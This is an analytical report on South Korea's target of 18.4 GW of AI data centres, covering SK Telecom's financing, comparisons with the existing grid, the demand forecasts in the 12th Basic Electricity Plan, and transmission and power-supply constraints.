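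Stockbrokers were more enthusiastic, and raised their target prices for SK Telecom's shares or kept their advice to buy after it announced SK Hyper (노, 2026, *AI 데이터센터에 승부 건 SK텔레콤···주가 재평가 기대감 커진다*). They were optimistic partly because a separate company would lower SK Telecom's financial burden, with others paying for the data centres. They also expected the market to value SK Telecom more highly around 2028, once the first stage at Ulsan was running.

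Tim Hatt of GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the phone companies' trade association, called SK Horizon a "good example" of how to fund large AI data centres, because SK Telecom had brought in outside money and kept control. His colleague Radhika Gupta added that the model depends on a company's ability to attract investors and on government support. SK Telecom has some of both, but raising 3 trillion won for a business with existing data centres is much easier than raising 350 trillion won for new ones.

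Shareholders mainly worry that SK Telecom will ask them for the money. In July, Korean media reported that KKR was considering an investment and that a capital increase of about 1 trillion won was under discussion. SK Telecom replied that it had made no decisions, according to Newsquawk's *Sk Telecom (SKM/017670 KS) announces no decisions made on AI data centre*. Within weeks, KKR invested in SK Horizon.

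At the August results call, Park said SK Telecom could comfortably pay this year's 330 billion won for SK Hyper out of its free cash flow. The company's operating profit for the quarter was 566 billion won. He promised to limit direct investment to what the company could afford while keeping its finances sound and its dividend stable. That should reassure shareholders, but it restricts how much SK Telecom can put into the 15 GW.

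Less than a year before the mega projects, SK Telecom's plans were much closer to its income. In September 2025 it planned to invest about 5 trillion won in AI over five years, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom forms AI CIC in-house company to pursue internal AI innovation* (2025). That would pay for about 70 MW at today's estimate. The plans have kept growing since June. 박 reported in October that Chung Suk-geun, who runs SK Hyper, had told staff about a plan for another 5 GW abroad by 2035. At 70 trillion won per gigawatt, this would cost another 350 trillion won, which SK would have to raise while still looking for money to build in South Korea.

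## How does 18.4 GW compare with Korea's data centres and grid today?

At full size, the planned data centres would use about 16 times as much electricity as all of South Korea's existing ones, or more than a fifth of what the country's power stations generated in 2025. Some other comparisons give multiples half as large because the published figures for existing data centres measure different things.

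### Most of today's data centres are small and close to Seoul

South Korea had 161 data centres in 2024, up from 139 in 2020, according to Asia Economy. Seo's presentation for Samil PwC, which uses industry-association data, puts the 2024 total at 165. Of these, 58 are commercial centres that rent out space. Companies and public bodies run the other 107 mainly for their own use.

KEPCO's contracts allowed the 161 centres to draw up to 2.5 GW in 2024, an average of about 16 MW each. The 1 GW that SK plans at Ulsan would equal the contracted power of more than 60 average centres. SK Broadband's Gasan centre in Seoul, a large city centre that opened in 2021, has ten floors above ground, five below and an IT load of 46 MW. It would take 22 buildings like that to reach 1 GW of IT load.

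About 60 per cent of the country's data centres, and about 75 per cent of privately run ones, are in Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi province, according to 서's regional counts. Phase one would reverse this pattern, because none of its 8.4 GW is in the Seoul area. Even if all of today's 2.5 GW were in the Seoul area, it would have only 23 per cent of the combined capacity. New data centres around Seoul would raise that share a little.

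### Today's data centres draw just under 1 GW on average

The best figure for data centres' electricity use is a projection from the government's 11th Basic Plan. It expected them to use 8.2 TWh in 2025, according to Asia Economy's *AI Electricity Consumption Increased Sixfold in 4 Years*. That is an average of 0.94 GW. Official forecasts in 서's presentation put their peak demand that year at 1.2 GW.

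| Measure | Figure | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted power, 2024 | 2.5 GW | 161 centres |
| Peak demand, 2025 (projected) | 1.2 GW | All centres |
| Average draw, 2025 (projected) | 0.94 GW | All centres |
| IT load, 2025 | About 0.85 GW | 58 commercial centres |
| Receiving capacity, 2024 | 0.73 GW | 58 commercial centres |

The last two rows conflict, since computers can't use more power than their buildings can receive. The IT-load figure comes from a market-research company's press release for its *South Korea Colocation Data Center Portfolio Analysis Report 2025-2028* (2025). It may include centres that opened after 2024, or capacity that operators have planned but not yet installed. The contracted and projected figures are safer to use for comparison because they cover the whole country.

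On average, the existing centres draw only about 37 per cent of their contracted power, partly because new centres often take years to fill.

서's chart shows that KEPCO could supply 776 MW of the 906 MW in new requests from data centres. Asia Economy's article mistakes that 776 MW for the total contracted capacity of data centres in 2023, and concludes that their consumption could rise sixfold in four years. The centres already running had contracts for far more than 776 MW.

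Applications for power are also a poor guide to what companies will build. Companies had applied for 49.4 GW for 732 new data centres by 2029, according to 이투데이. An audit found that 67.7 per cent of the notices KEPCO had issued about electricity use did not reflect real demand.

### The full target is about 7 or 16 times what exists now

The 18.4 GW target is almost 20 times the 0.94 GW that existing data centres draw on average, but this ratio overstates the increase because 18.4 GW is the most the new sites could draw. The table uses the same measure for old and new sites in each comparison, and assumes a load factor of 80 per cent to estimate the new sites' energy use.

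| Compared by | Today | Phase one (8.4 GW) | Full target (18.4 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in a year | 8.2 TWh | 59 TWh (7.2 times) | 129 TWh (15.7 times) |
| Peak demand | 1.2 GW | 8.4 GW (7.0 times) | 18.4 GW (15.3 times) |
| Contracted power | 2.5 GW | 8.4 GW (3.4 times) | 18.4 GW (7.4 times) |

The first two rows apply if the target refers to the sites' maximum power draw, and the third applies if it refers to the capacity in their grid contracts. All the multiples cover only new capacity and exclude existing centres.

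Even if 18.4 GW is contracted power, energy use would probably rise by much more than 7.4 times, because the new sites are likely to use a larger share of their contracted power than today's centres do. Owners who have spent around 50 trillion won per gigawatt on computers have a strong reason to keep them in use. Park Woo-young of the Korea Energy Economics Institute, a state research body, expects AI data centres to run at high load around the clock, ZDNet Korea reported from a public debate in August.

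### It would use about a fifth of the country's electricity

South Korea generated 596 TWh of electricity in 2025. Park estimated that the full 18.4 GW would use about 121 TWh a year, which implies a load factor of 75 per cent. At an 80 per cent load factor, it would use 129 TWh.

| Load factor | Phase one | Share of 2025 generation | Full target | Share of 2025 generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
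| 80% | 59 TWh | 10% | 129 TWh | 22% |
| 75% (Park's estimate) | 55 TWh | 9% | 121 TWh | 20% |
| 60% | 44 TWh | 7% | 97 TWh | 16% |
| 37% (today's ratio of average draw to contracted power) | 27 TWh | 5% | 60 TWh | 10% |

The 60 per cent row could describe campuses that are still filling up, or that have fewer customers than their owners hoped. If the 18.4 GW is IT load, the highest estimate rises to 168 TWh, or 28 per cent of 2025 generation. Power stations would also need to generate slightly more than the sites use, because some electricity is lost in transmission.

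South Korea's 26 nuclear reactors supply about a third of its electricity, coal 29 per cent, gas 27 per cent and renewables 11 per cent, according to The Next Web's *South Korea’s AI boom could need 20 new nuclear reactors*. At those shares, 129 TWh is about twice what the country's renewables generate in a year, or the annual output of 17 average reactors.

The increase in peak demand would be smaller in percentage terms. The national peak is now around 100 GW. The new sites would add 14.7 GW, or about 15 per cent, if they were drawing 80 per cent of their maximum at the peak, and 18 per cent if they were all at their maximum. Electricity planners had forecast less data-centre demand than this, at 11.9 GW for 2040, and in October the government was considering cutting that forecast by 3 to 4 GW, according to 서울신문's *“AIDC 전력 수요 생각보다 안 커”… 3~4GW 제외될 듯* (2026).

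The percentages differ because national demand rises and falls, while a data centre's demand stays fairly steady. Average generation in 2025 was 68 GW, about two-thirds of the peak. A data centre running all night uses power when power stations would otherwise be idle, so it raises total energy use by a larger percentage than it raises peak demand.

Park expects the planned chip plants to need 20 GW and 140 TWh a year by 2041, on top of the data centres' demand. Together, the plants and data centres would use about 260 TWh a year, or 44 per cent of what South Korea generated in 2025.

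### Phase one needs 2.8 GW a year, up from 0.2 GW

KEPCO's contracts with data centres grew from 1.6 GW in 2020 to 2.5 GW in 2024, an average of 225 MW a year. Commercial centres accounted for only part of that growth. Their receiving capacity rose from 438 MW to 731 MW over the same period, or 73 MW a year.

None of the phase-one capacity was running in early December 2026. The required pace from 2027 onwards is therefore:

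| Period | Capacity to add | Per year | Compared with 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–29 | 8.4 GW | 2.8 GW | 12 times |
| 2030–35 | 10 GW | 1.7 GW | 7 times |
| 2027–35 | 18.4 GW | 2.0 GW | 9 times |

Even if all 0.9 GW of the growth from 2020 to 2024 had come in a single year, phase one would still need three times that much in each of three years.

The projects for which companies have set definite dates would add 1.5 GW by the end of 2029. That is 0.5 GW a year, about twice the recent pace. To reach the target, South Korea would then have to add the remaining 16.9 GW in six years, or about 2.8 GW a year.

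Developers were already speeding up before the government set its target. The property firm CBRE reported in July 2026 that commercial data-centre capacity in the Seoul area had grown by about 20 per cent a year since 2021 and should pass 1,450 MW by 2028. But it forecast no more than 300 MW of new IT load there in any year up to 2028.

Approvals for grid connections suggest a somewhat faster pace. By March 2026, companies had applied for 33,592 MW of data-centre capacity under the grid impact assessment, which began in 2024, and officials had approved 1,010 MW. That is more than 500 MW of approvals a year, although companies may not build all of it.

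Larger sites might make faster growth easier. The number of data centres rose by only 22 between 2020 and 2024, and each new one needed its own land, permits and customers. A developer that builds ten identical halls on one campus can repeat the design and keep the same workers. The gain is smaller if the halls must all wait for one large substation or power line, because a single delay could then hold up hundreds of megawatts.

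### The United States has grown this fast, but with tenants already signed

Data-centre capacity under construction in the main US markets rose thirteenfold, from 458 MW in 2020 to 5,994 MW in 2025, according to CBRE. This shows that the industry can expand very quickly when customers want the space.

South Korea's schedule is also ambitious compared with US growth. Customers in those US markets took up 2,498 MW more capacity in 2025 than they gave up. In phase one, South Korea would have to open slightly more than that every year from 2027 to 2029. CBRE's count probably leaves out many campuses that technology companies build for themselves, so total US growth is likely to be larger.

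US developers had more certainty about demand because tenants had already reserved about 80 per cent of the capacity under construction in 2025. In South Korea, two phase-one sites are under construction, and only Ulsan has a named customer.

Data centres use 4 to 5 per cent of US electricity, and their share could reach 9 to 17 per cent by 2030, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026*, a study by the power industry research institute EPRI. In South Korea, their share is now about 1.4 per cent of generation. It would be about 19 per cent if the full target were running and nothing else changed, or 16 per cent if the new chip plants were also running, because the plants would add to total electricity use. Both figures are near the top of EPRI's range for the United States, though South Korea would reach that level five years later.

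South Korea's target is also one and a half times the 12.2 GW of data centres operating in the whole Asia-Pacific region at the end of 2024. PwC expected the region to have 26.1 GW in 2028. It put the capacity planned or under construction in Tokyo, Mumbai, Melbourne and Johor at just over 5 GW in total, which is less than phase one of South Korea's plan. These figures date from before the June announcement, and Japan and other countries have probably added plans since then.

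South Korea would remain a fairly small part of the world market. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that data centres worldwide would use 565 TWh in 2026, up from 447 TWh in 2025. That one-year increase of 118 TWh is almost as much as the full 18.4 GW would use annually, and South Korea would need nine years to add that capacity.

### Donghae is not yet the largest site even in South Korea

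At its full 2.4 GW, GS's campus at Donghae would nearly match the contracted power of all South Korea's existing data centres and equal a fifth of the Asia-Pacific data-centre capacity operating at the end of 2024. It would certainly be among the largest in the region, and some accounts say it will be the largest AI data centre in Asia.

서's presentation lists a larger proposal than Donghae, for at least 3 GW of AI data centres at Solaseado, a new town in Haenam on the south-west coast. That may be a cluster of separate centres, in which case Donghae could still be the largest single campus. Outside Asia, Meta is planning 5 GW on one site, which would be twice the size of Donghae.

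The 100 MW under construction at Donghae is slightly smaller than the first stage at Ulsan. Rivals elsewhere in Asia will have about four more years to build before the full campus opens.

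## How much of the target have the electricity planners counted?

Electricity planners have included phase one of the target, 8.4 of the 18.4 GW (46 per cent), in the forecast South Korea will use to decide how many power stations to build. They have put off counting phase two. The included share may fall to about a third, because the climate minister told parliament in October that companies had confirmed fewer data-centre projects than he expected.

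The forecast is part of the 12th Basic Plan, which covers electricity supply and demand from 2026 to 2040. A data centre that the planners leave out can still apply for a grid connection, but the government won't have planned any power stations to serve it.

### How the planners forecast demand

The government must draw up a new Basic Plan every two years, according to *｢제11차 전력수급기본계획｣ 실무안 공개* (2024), a summary of the draft 11th plan by the law firm Shin & Kim. A committee that includes several university professors prepares the demand forecast.

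The committee starts with "model demand", which projects past electricity use forward in line with expected economic growth. Past use doesn't include chip plants and data centres not yet built, so the committee adds separate amounts for advanced industries (mostly semiconductors), data centres and electrification (the switch from burning fuel to using electricity in vehicles, heating and factories). It then subtracts demand management, the savings from efficiency programmes and from customers who agree to use less when the grid is busy.

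In the draft 11th plan, the calculation for peak demand in 2038 was:

128.9 GW (model demand) + 16.7 GW (additions) − 16.3 GW (demand management) = 129.3 GW

The planners then added a 22 per cent reserve in case power stations break down, so the country would need 157.8 GW of capacity in total. Each extra gigawatt of forecast peak demand therefore requires 1.22 GW of power stations.

In the 11th plan, which the government completed in February 2025, the planners expected data centres to use 30 TWh in 2038 and draw 6.2 GW at the peak, according to Asia Business Daily's *2038 Data Center Power Consumption Projected at 30 TWh*. But they added only 4.4 GW for data centres to the model demand, as Asia Business Daily's *Government Finalizes 11th Basic Electricity Plan* reported. The model demand presumably already included the other 1.8 GW, because data centres were part of the past trend. If the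 12th plan works the same way, its data-centre figures are also additions to the model demand, and total data-centre demand would be somewhat higher than those figures.

The 11th plan based its data-centre forecast on applications to KEPCO. By August 2023, 117 data centres had applied for 7.3 GW of contracted power by 2027, and KEPCO thought it could supply 4.7 GW of that. The planners forecast 6.2 GW for 2038, less than the 7.3 GW companies had requested for 2027, so they were already discounting the applications heavily.

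For the 12th plan, Kim Ji-hyo of the university KAIST developed a new model based on the number of servers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Peak Power Demand Projected to Reach 131.8 GW by 2040*. In April 2026 the committee used it to forecast that data centres would use an extra 26.5 TWh a year by 2040, up from 15.5 TWh in the 11th plan. The forecast addition to peak demand fell slightly, from 4.4 to 4.0 GW. These changes would be consistent with the planners now expecting data centres to run much more steadily, as the April figures imply a load factor of 76 per cent, against 40 per cent for the additions in the 11th plan.

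In April, the committee forecast that South Korea would use between 657.6 and 694.1 TWh in 2040, up from 549.8 TWh in 2024, The Korea Times (2026) reported. In the base case, the lower of its two scenarios, peak demand would reach 131.8 GW, only 2.5 GW above the 11th plan's figure for 2038. South Korea usually builds large reactors in pairs that supply 2.8 GW, so a nuclear industry source thought the increase might be too small to justify another pair, according to Asia Business Daily's *Power Facilities Must Increase 1.4 Times in 15 Years*.

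### Most of the August increase came from chip plants

The Three Mega Projects made the April forecast out of date. On 18 August the climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, promised to re-examine demand "from scratch" (Asia Business Daily's *Kim Sung-hwan*). Two days later, at a public forum in the National Assembly, the committee raised its forecast of the 2040 peak to 158.4 GW in the base case and 165 GW in the high case. 이 (2026), in *메가프로젝트發 전력수요 급증…2040년 최대전력 165GW까지 높인다*, described the figures as provisional.

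The base case changed as follows:

| Part of the 2040 peak | April | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model demand | 124.8 GW | 125.8 GW | +1.0 GW |
| Advanced industries, mostly chip plants | 4.0 GW | 24.6 GW | +20.6 GW |
| Data centres | 4.0 GW | 11.9 GW | +7.9 GW |
| Electrification | 17.2 GW | 17.0 GW | −0.2 GW |
| Demand management (implied) | −18.2 GW | −20.9 GW | −2.7 GW |
| **National peak** | **131.8 GW** | **158.4 GW** | **+26.6 GW** |

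The first four rows come from Money Today's *Projected 70% Increase in Peak Power Demand by 2040* (2026) and Asia Business Daily's *Impact of Mega Projects Maximum Power Demand Up 19.4%* (2026). The demand-management row is the difference between the increases in the other rows, which total 29.5 GW, and the 26.6 GW rise in the national peak.

Chip plants account for about 70 per cent of those increases and data centres for 27 per cent. The committee raised the chip figure to include four new plants in Honam, the earlier completion of a large cluster at Yongin, and expansions at Pyeongtaek and Cheongju. Faster expected economic growth added only about 1 GW.

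The split is similar for energy. Forecast extra use by advanced industries rose from 29.3 to 170.5 TWh a year, and by data centres from 26.5 to 84.9 TWh, according to 비즈한국's *Inflated by 6 Times Due to 'Rosy' Semiconductor Outlook?*. The forecast for national consumption in 2040 rose from 657.6 to 847.3 TWh.

Asia Business Daily's *Power Demand Surges by 38GW for AI and Semiconductors* reported Park Woo-young's estimates the same day. The committee added almost exactly the 20 GW and 140 TWh a year that Park expects chip plants to need, but less than half of what Park expects the full data-centre target to need.

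### The planners counted 10.8 GW of the 20.8 GW that companies listed

By August, companies had plans for 20.8 GW of contracted power for AI data centres by 2040. The committee counted 10.8 GW of this in the 12th plan as the first-phase target and left the other 10 GW, the second-phase target, for the next plan. According to The Next Web, the details of the first phase were firm enough to count, but the rest was too uncertain.

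The committee applied the same kind of filter to chip companies' plans for about 40 GW of contracted power. It gave priority to the 36.8 GW it considered most feasible, or 92 per cent of the total, compared with 52 per cent for data centres.

The difference is reasonable. Samsung and SK Hynix will own and use the chip plants themselves. Both have signed a deal with KEPCO for power at Yongin and Honam, according to a photo caption in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ambition faces power crunch*. But most of the planned data centres still have no named site or customer.

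The committee left phase two out because of doubts about whether it will happen, not because of its date, since phase two is due in 2035 and the 12th plan runs to 2040. If the next plan comes out on schedule in 2028, the government will have about seven years to provide power for those 10 GW. Offshore wind farms, their power lines and nuclear reactors all take about ten years to build, so waiting for the next plan limits which kinds of power could be ready by 2035.

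### How does 10.8 GW become 7.9 GW?

Reports of the forum don't show how the 10.8 GW of contracted power relates to the 7.9 GW added to peak demand. The most likely explanation is that customers seldom draw all the power their contracts allow. The committee would get 7.9 GW by assuming that the new data centres draw 73 per cent of their contracted power at the national peak.

That share is plausible. South Korea's existing data centres draw about 48 per cent of their contracted power at peak, and AI data centres should draw a larger share. In the committee's chip figures, added peak demand is a similar share of contracted power, at 67 per cent (24.6 GW of 36.8 GW).

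The committee may also have deducted projects that the April forecast already covered. SK, for example, was building at Ulsan well before April. If the new sites draw 80 per cent of their contracted power, they would add 8.6 GW, and subtracting 0.7 GW of overlap would give the same 7.9 GW. Overlap alone is unlikely to explain the figure, because it would have to be 2.9 GW, most of the 4.0 GW that the April forecast added for all data centres.

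The planners seem to expect the new sites to be heavily used. An extra 58.4 TWh a year is an average draw of 6.7 GW, which is 84 per cent of the 7.9 GW peak and 62 per cent of the contracted power.

### Why are both totals 2.4 GW higher than in June?

The planners' totals of 10.8 and 20.8 GW are each 2.4 GW higher than the 8.4 and 18.4 GW in the June announcement. Phase two is 10 GW in both sets of figures, so the whole difference is in phase one.

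A switch from IT load to grid power would explain the phase-one figure, since 8.4 GW of IT load would need 10.8 GW from the grid at a PUE of 1.29. But the same conversion would raise phase two to about 12.9 GW, and the planners left it at 10 GW. They could have converted only phase one, which has detailed plans, but the total would then mix grid power with IT load.

The planners' list more likely includes data centres outside the June allocation. Gumi and Haenam, the two projects already under construction that don't count towards the target, would add only about 160 MW. The rest would have to come from larger proposals, such as the one for at least 3 GW at Solaseado in the south-west.

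The gap is also exactly the size of GS's campus at Donghae. Someone could have counted the campus twice, once from the government's list and once from the company's submission, but the matching number is the only evidence for this.

Under any of these explanations, the planners have counted 8.4 GW of the government's target. But if the extra 2.4 GW is for other projects, those projects also account for part of the 7.9 GW of added peak demand, and only about 6.1 GW comes from the 18.4 GW target.

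### Critics say the planners trusted the companies too much

The committee has published a base case and a high case but no low one. In April, Yoo Seung-hoon of Seoul National University of Science and Technology argued that a forecast with an "acceleration scenario" also needed a deceleration scenario. Kim Eun-seong of the research group NEXT warned the same month that the forecast would be too high if it did not account for industries that may use less electricity, such as petrochemicals. The August forecast still had only two scenarios, although by then it depended far more on the plans of a few companies. 비즈한국 lists the risks the forecast left out, including a slump in chip sales, the end of the AI investment boom, and cancelled projects.

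The government published two scenarios because it was unsure how quickly AI and electrification would spread, 이 reported, but the committee used 11.9 GW for data centres in both. The forecast therefore doesn't show how the peak would change if companies built more or fewer data centres.

Critics also suspect double counting. Economic growth forecasts already include some of the chip industry's expansion, so adding the chip plants separately may count the same electricity twice. The planners said in April that they remove any overlap with model demand. The August revision can't have added much double counting through economic growth, because the higher growth forecast raised the peak by only about 1 GW. The 125.8 GW of model demand could contain more, but outsiders can't check that without the model.

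Han Ga-hee of the climate group Solutions for Our Climate considers this lack of information a serious problem, because outside experts can't judge whether the forecast is too high or too low. A representative of Climate Media Hub told iNews24 that the ministry had promised to be more open but did not publish its model or data with the April forecast. In the same article, Choi In-seon, a director of the energy company H Energy, argued that the assumptions about chips, servers and efficiency matter more than the number of gigawatts.

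This objection is strong for data centres. The planners had a model based on servers in April, then added 7.9 GW four months later because of company plans. They may have good reasons for the 73 per cent ratio and the extra 2.4 GW, but outsiders can only guess what they are.

Kim Byung-kwon, director of the Reform Platform for a Green Future, thinks leaving out phase two was not enough. He wants the planners to check whether companies can build all of phase one and run it at full capacity. The forecast is for 2040, and phase one could open several years late and still be using the power by then, so Kim's question matters most for data centres that companies may never build.

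### Who pays if the power stations aren't needed?

Power stations built for data centres that never open would still cost money. KEPCO makes "capacity payments" to generating companies to keep their plants available, even when the plants are idle. Han warned that KEPCO, which she said has about 200 trillion won of debt, would pass these costs on to the public through higher electricity prices or taxes. Heavy borrowing by KEPCO could also make it harder for private companies to raise money.

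Solutions for Our Climate estimates that, even with the lower demand in the 11th plan, the plan's new gas plants will run at only about 11 per cent of their capacity in 2038, or less than three hours a day on average. This doesn't prove the plants are wasteful, since every grid needs some plants that run only at the busiest times. Underuse is already a problem for privately owned coal plants on the east coast, which have more than 1 trillion won in unsettled payments, partly because the grid can't carry all their power.

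The planners add a 22 per cent reserve margin, which makes a forecasting mistake more expensive. With that margin, the 7.9 GW they added for data centres requires 9.6 GW of power stations, about the output of seven large reactors. The 20.6 GW for chip plants requires another 25 GW. If the forecast is too high, chip plants could therefore cause a much larger surplus than data centres, even though the chip plants' plans are firmer.

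NEXT's Kim suggested that large technology companies build their own power stations and grid connections, as he said some do in the United States, while the government speeds up permits. The companies would then lose the money they had spent on these if their data centres stayed empty. This might suit a foreign company with plenty of cash, but it would add to the cost of SK's plan, which already depends on outside investors.

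Supporters of the higher forecast worry more about a shortage. Kim Hee-jip of Seoul National University warned that it would be a strategic mistake to let a lack of electricity stop the country from pursuing AI and advanced manufacturing. At the August forum, the minister said that a company can prepare an AI data centre in two or three years, while the electricity infrastructure takes much longer. If the government waited until every customer had signed a contract, the power would arrive years after the data centres were ready.

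The planners don't want to count a site until it has customers, and customers could in turn wait for the planners to count it, so a low forecast could help to keep demand low.

The Korea Times, in its editorial, saw risks on both sides and called for the government to update its forecasts regularly as investment plans become firmer. iNews24 similarly argued for several scenarios, with the government building power stations in stages as companies invest. This approach seems to suit data centres better than a single fixed number. Companies plan to build most sites in blocks, and each block would give the planners better evidence. The approach works less well for power stations that take ten years to build, because the government has to commit to them before it has that evidence.

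### The minister expects to count fewer data centres

On 26 October the minister, Kim Sung-whan, gave the critics part of what they wanted. Lee Jong-bae of the opposition People Power Party asked him about data-centre demand at a parliamentary audit of his ministry. Kim replied that he would avoid both overestimating and underestimating it, but that it would be hard to include all of the "vague demand" in the 12th plan (송, 2026, *기후장관, AIDC 전력전망치 축소 시사…'12차 전기본 연말∼내년초 보고'*).

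Kim said the government had tried to include as much of the companies' demand as possible when it announced the mega projects, although their estimates were very hopeful. Once work began, fewer of the projects turned out to be definite than he had thought. His ministry was now reviewing how much to include. 이데일리's *김성환 “AIDC 전력수요 확정된 사업 많지 않아…12차 전기본에 현실적 반영* (2026) also reported that the ministry would consider how likely each project was to go ahead instead of accepting the companies' figures.

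The committee defended its August forecast by saying that it counted only demand with concrete plans. Two months later the minister responsible for the plan said that much of the demand was still unconfirmed, which undermines that defence.

The minister didn't say how far the forecast would fall. 서울신문 reported that the government considered the August forecast too high and was looking at cutting it by 3 to 4 GW. 송 interpreted the minister's words as a plan to count projects with definite investment and opening dates, rather than cut every project by the same percentage.

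A cut of 3 to 4 GW would leave 7.9 to 8.9 GW of the 11.9 GW for data centres. If the whole cut came from the demand added in August, 3.9 to 4.9 GW of that demand would remain. At the 73 per cent ratio, this would correspond to about 5.3 to 6.7 GW of contracted capacity, or roughly a third of the 18.4 GW target. The share would be smaller if some of that capacity belongs to projects outside the target.

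| What the planners count | Contracted capacity | Added to the 2040 peak since April |
|---|---|---|
| Everything companies listed | 20.8 GW | 15.2 GW |
| August forecast | 10.8 GW | 7.9 GW |
| After a cut of 3 to 4 GW | 5.3–6.7 GW | 3.9–4.9 GW |
| Only phase-one capacity with a named site | 3.6 GW | 2.6 GW |
| Only phase-one capacity under construction | 0.2 GW | 0.15 GW |

All the rows use the 73 per cent ratio, so the first and the last three are rough. They suggest that even after the reported cut, the forecast would include more capacity than the companies have found sites for, and about 30 times what they are building.

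In June the minister promised to supply at least 8 GW to AI data centres outside the Seoul area, close to the 7.9 GW that the planners added in August. The reduced forecast would provide for about half of that. He could still keep the promise by counting more data centres in the next plan, if companies commit to them in time.

The cut would have little effect on the national peak. Demand would still peak at about 155 GW in 2040, some 23 GW higher than in the April forecast, because the chip plants would remain. But with the reserve included, the cut would remove the need for 3.7 to 4.9 GW of power stations, which is more than two large reactors supply. The data-centre figure could therefore affect how many reactors the government decides to build.

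The plan is late. The committee had hoped to publish a draft as early as the first half of 2026, and in August the minister was aiming for October. At the audit he said he would probably report the plan to the National Assembly in late December or early January, because a public deliberation on nuclear power had to finish first. The citizens taking part were due to meet from 11 to 13 December.

In early December, 11.9 GW was still the latest published forecast for data centres. The main development since the audit is that construction started at Donghae on 28 November, which gives the planners a stronger reason to count at least part of GS's campus. Counting SK's 4 GW outside Ulsan is harder to justify under the minister's approach, because SK has not announced a site or an opening date for any of it.

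## Where would the power come from, and can the grid deliver it?

South Korea could probably run the first few gigawatts of AI data centres on power stations it already has. Several of the regions chosen for phase one have plants that produce more than local customers use, or more than the lines out of the region can carry. Connecting very large sites is harder, because a major transmission line takes about ten years to build and the government wants phase one by 2029. Phase two's 10 GW has no specific power supply yet, and the next large reactors on new sites won't open until after the 2035 deadline.

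### What stands behind the promise of 8 GW

In June, climate minister Kim Sung-whan promised 8 GW to data centres outside the Seoul area, enough to cover 95 per cent of phase one. Han's account of the briefing lists the sources as solar, wind, large and small nuclear reactors, and gas plants that would later switch to hydrogen. It gives no amount for any of them and no list of plants or substations.

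The planners' August forecast partly supports the promise, but it is for 2040 and the minister expects to lower it. The promised list of 345-kilovolt substations with spare capacity is only partly new. KEPCO had already put such information online for 83 substations in 2022, according to Kwon's *Regional Available Power Capacity Can Now Be Checked*. The list helps companies find existing capacity but doesn't add any.

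New grid capacity would have to come from KEPCO's building programme. The company plans to spend 72.8 trillion won by 2038, including 28.2 trillion on 345-kilovolt lines, according to Asia Economy's *Even an Oversupply of GPUs Is Useless Without Power*. The transmission network would grow by 72 per cent and the number of substations by 43 per cent. KEPCO finished this plan a year before the government announced the 18.4 GW target, so it doesn't allow for most of the new sites. The programme is also running late, and ZDNet Korea reported from the August forum that 30 of the 54 transmission and substation projects in the 11th Basic Plan will probably miss their dates.

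The chip companies reached a power supply deal with KEPCO in August, but neither KEPCO nor the data-centre builders have announced a similar deal for the 8 GW.

Nobody has promised power for the other 10 GW, which the planners left for the next Basic Plan. At a load factor of 80 per cent, those sites would use about 70 TWh a year. In August, climate ministry officials told President Lee that they would build transmission lines ahead of demand so that data centres could connect immediately (Jung 2026, *Korea unveils plan to power AI boom entirely with clean energy*). To do that for phase two, they would have to choose routes before SK has chosen sites.

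### What it takes to connect a 1 GW site

A data centre of 1 GW needs four things from the electricity system:

1. Power stations have to generate up to 1 GW for it at any hour. With the planners' reserve margin, that takes a little less than one large reactor.
2. High-voltage lines have to carry the power to the area. The current in a three-phase line is the power divided by √3 times the voltage, so 1 GW needs about 1,670 amps at 345 kilovolts and 3,750 amps at 154 kilovolts, the next level down on the Korean grid. Losses rise with the square of the current. The same wire would therefore lose five times as much power at 154 kilovolts.
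3. A 345-kilovolt substation has to have room for the new customer. Its transformers reduce the voltage to a level the site can use. With transformers of 0.5 GW each, the site would need two.
4. The supply has to continue if any one line or transformer fails, a standard that engineers call the N-1 rule. The site would need two circuits that could each carry the full 1 GW, and a third transformer.

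Data centres also have their own batteries and, usually, generators. These can cover a short failure, but not a line that is out of service for weeks.

The first 100 MW of a campus is far easier to connect than the rest because an ordinary 154-kilovolt line can carry it. This may be why GS got permission for its first block at Donghae within months. A quick start at 100 MW is therefore weak evidence that the same site can get 1 GW by 2029.

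The building times for the larger pieces don't fit the government's schedule:

| What has to be built | Usual time | Ready if work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Gas plant with imported turbines | 5–6 years for the turbines alone | Late 2031 at the earliest |
| Large reactor, accelerated | At least 7–8 years | Late 2033 at the earliest |
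| Large reactor, normal pace | 9–10 years | Late 2035 to late 2036 |
| Offshore wind farm | About 10 years | About 2036 |
| Major transmission line | About 10 years | About 2036 |

The climate minister gave the figure for data centres. The turbine times come from *South Korea's KRW 4,700 trillion AI and semiconductor mega-project* by Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, and the times for offshore wind and power lines come from The Next Web. The reactor times come from The Korea Times' *Chip fabs, AI data centers put Korea's nuclear policy back in focus* (2026). Finding a site for a reactor and getting permits can add several more years.

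Solar farms and batteries are much quicker to build, often taking a year or two once they have permits and a grid connection. Apart from these, phase one would have to run on plants and lines that already exist or are well under way.

### Where a data centre would relieve the grid

A new data centre can relieve or strain the grid, depending on which side of a bottleneck it is on. If full transmission lines are limiting a power station's output, a data centre built nearby allows the station to generate more without a new long-distance line. A data centre at the far end of the same lines makes the congestion worse.

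Seoul is at the far end of most of the transmission lines. The lines into the capital region are congested for more than 60 per cent of the year, according to 신 (2026), in *수도권 '전기길' 1년 중 60% 꽉 막혔다*. This is the strongest technical argument for building data centres outside the capital region, but the four regions differ greatly.

| Region | Phase one | Condition of the local system | Likely effect of data centres |
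|---|---|---|---|
| Gangwon | 2.4 GW | Power stations lack lines to send out their output | Relief at first, but the coal plants are to close by 2040 |
| Yeongnam | 3 GW | Capacity is 15.9 GW above the region's own peak | Relief on the lines north |
| Honam | 1 GW | Too much solar on some days, big new chip plants coming | Relief at midday, strain in the evening |
| Chungcheong | 2 GW | Some solar cuts expected, coal plants to close | Unclear until the sites are known |

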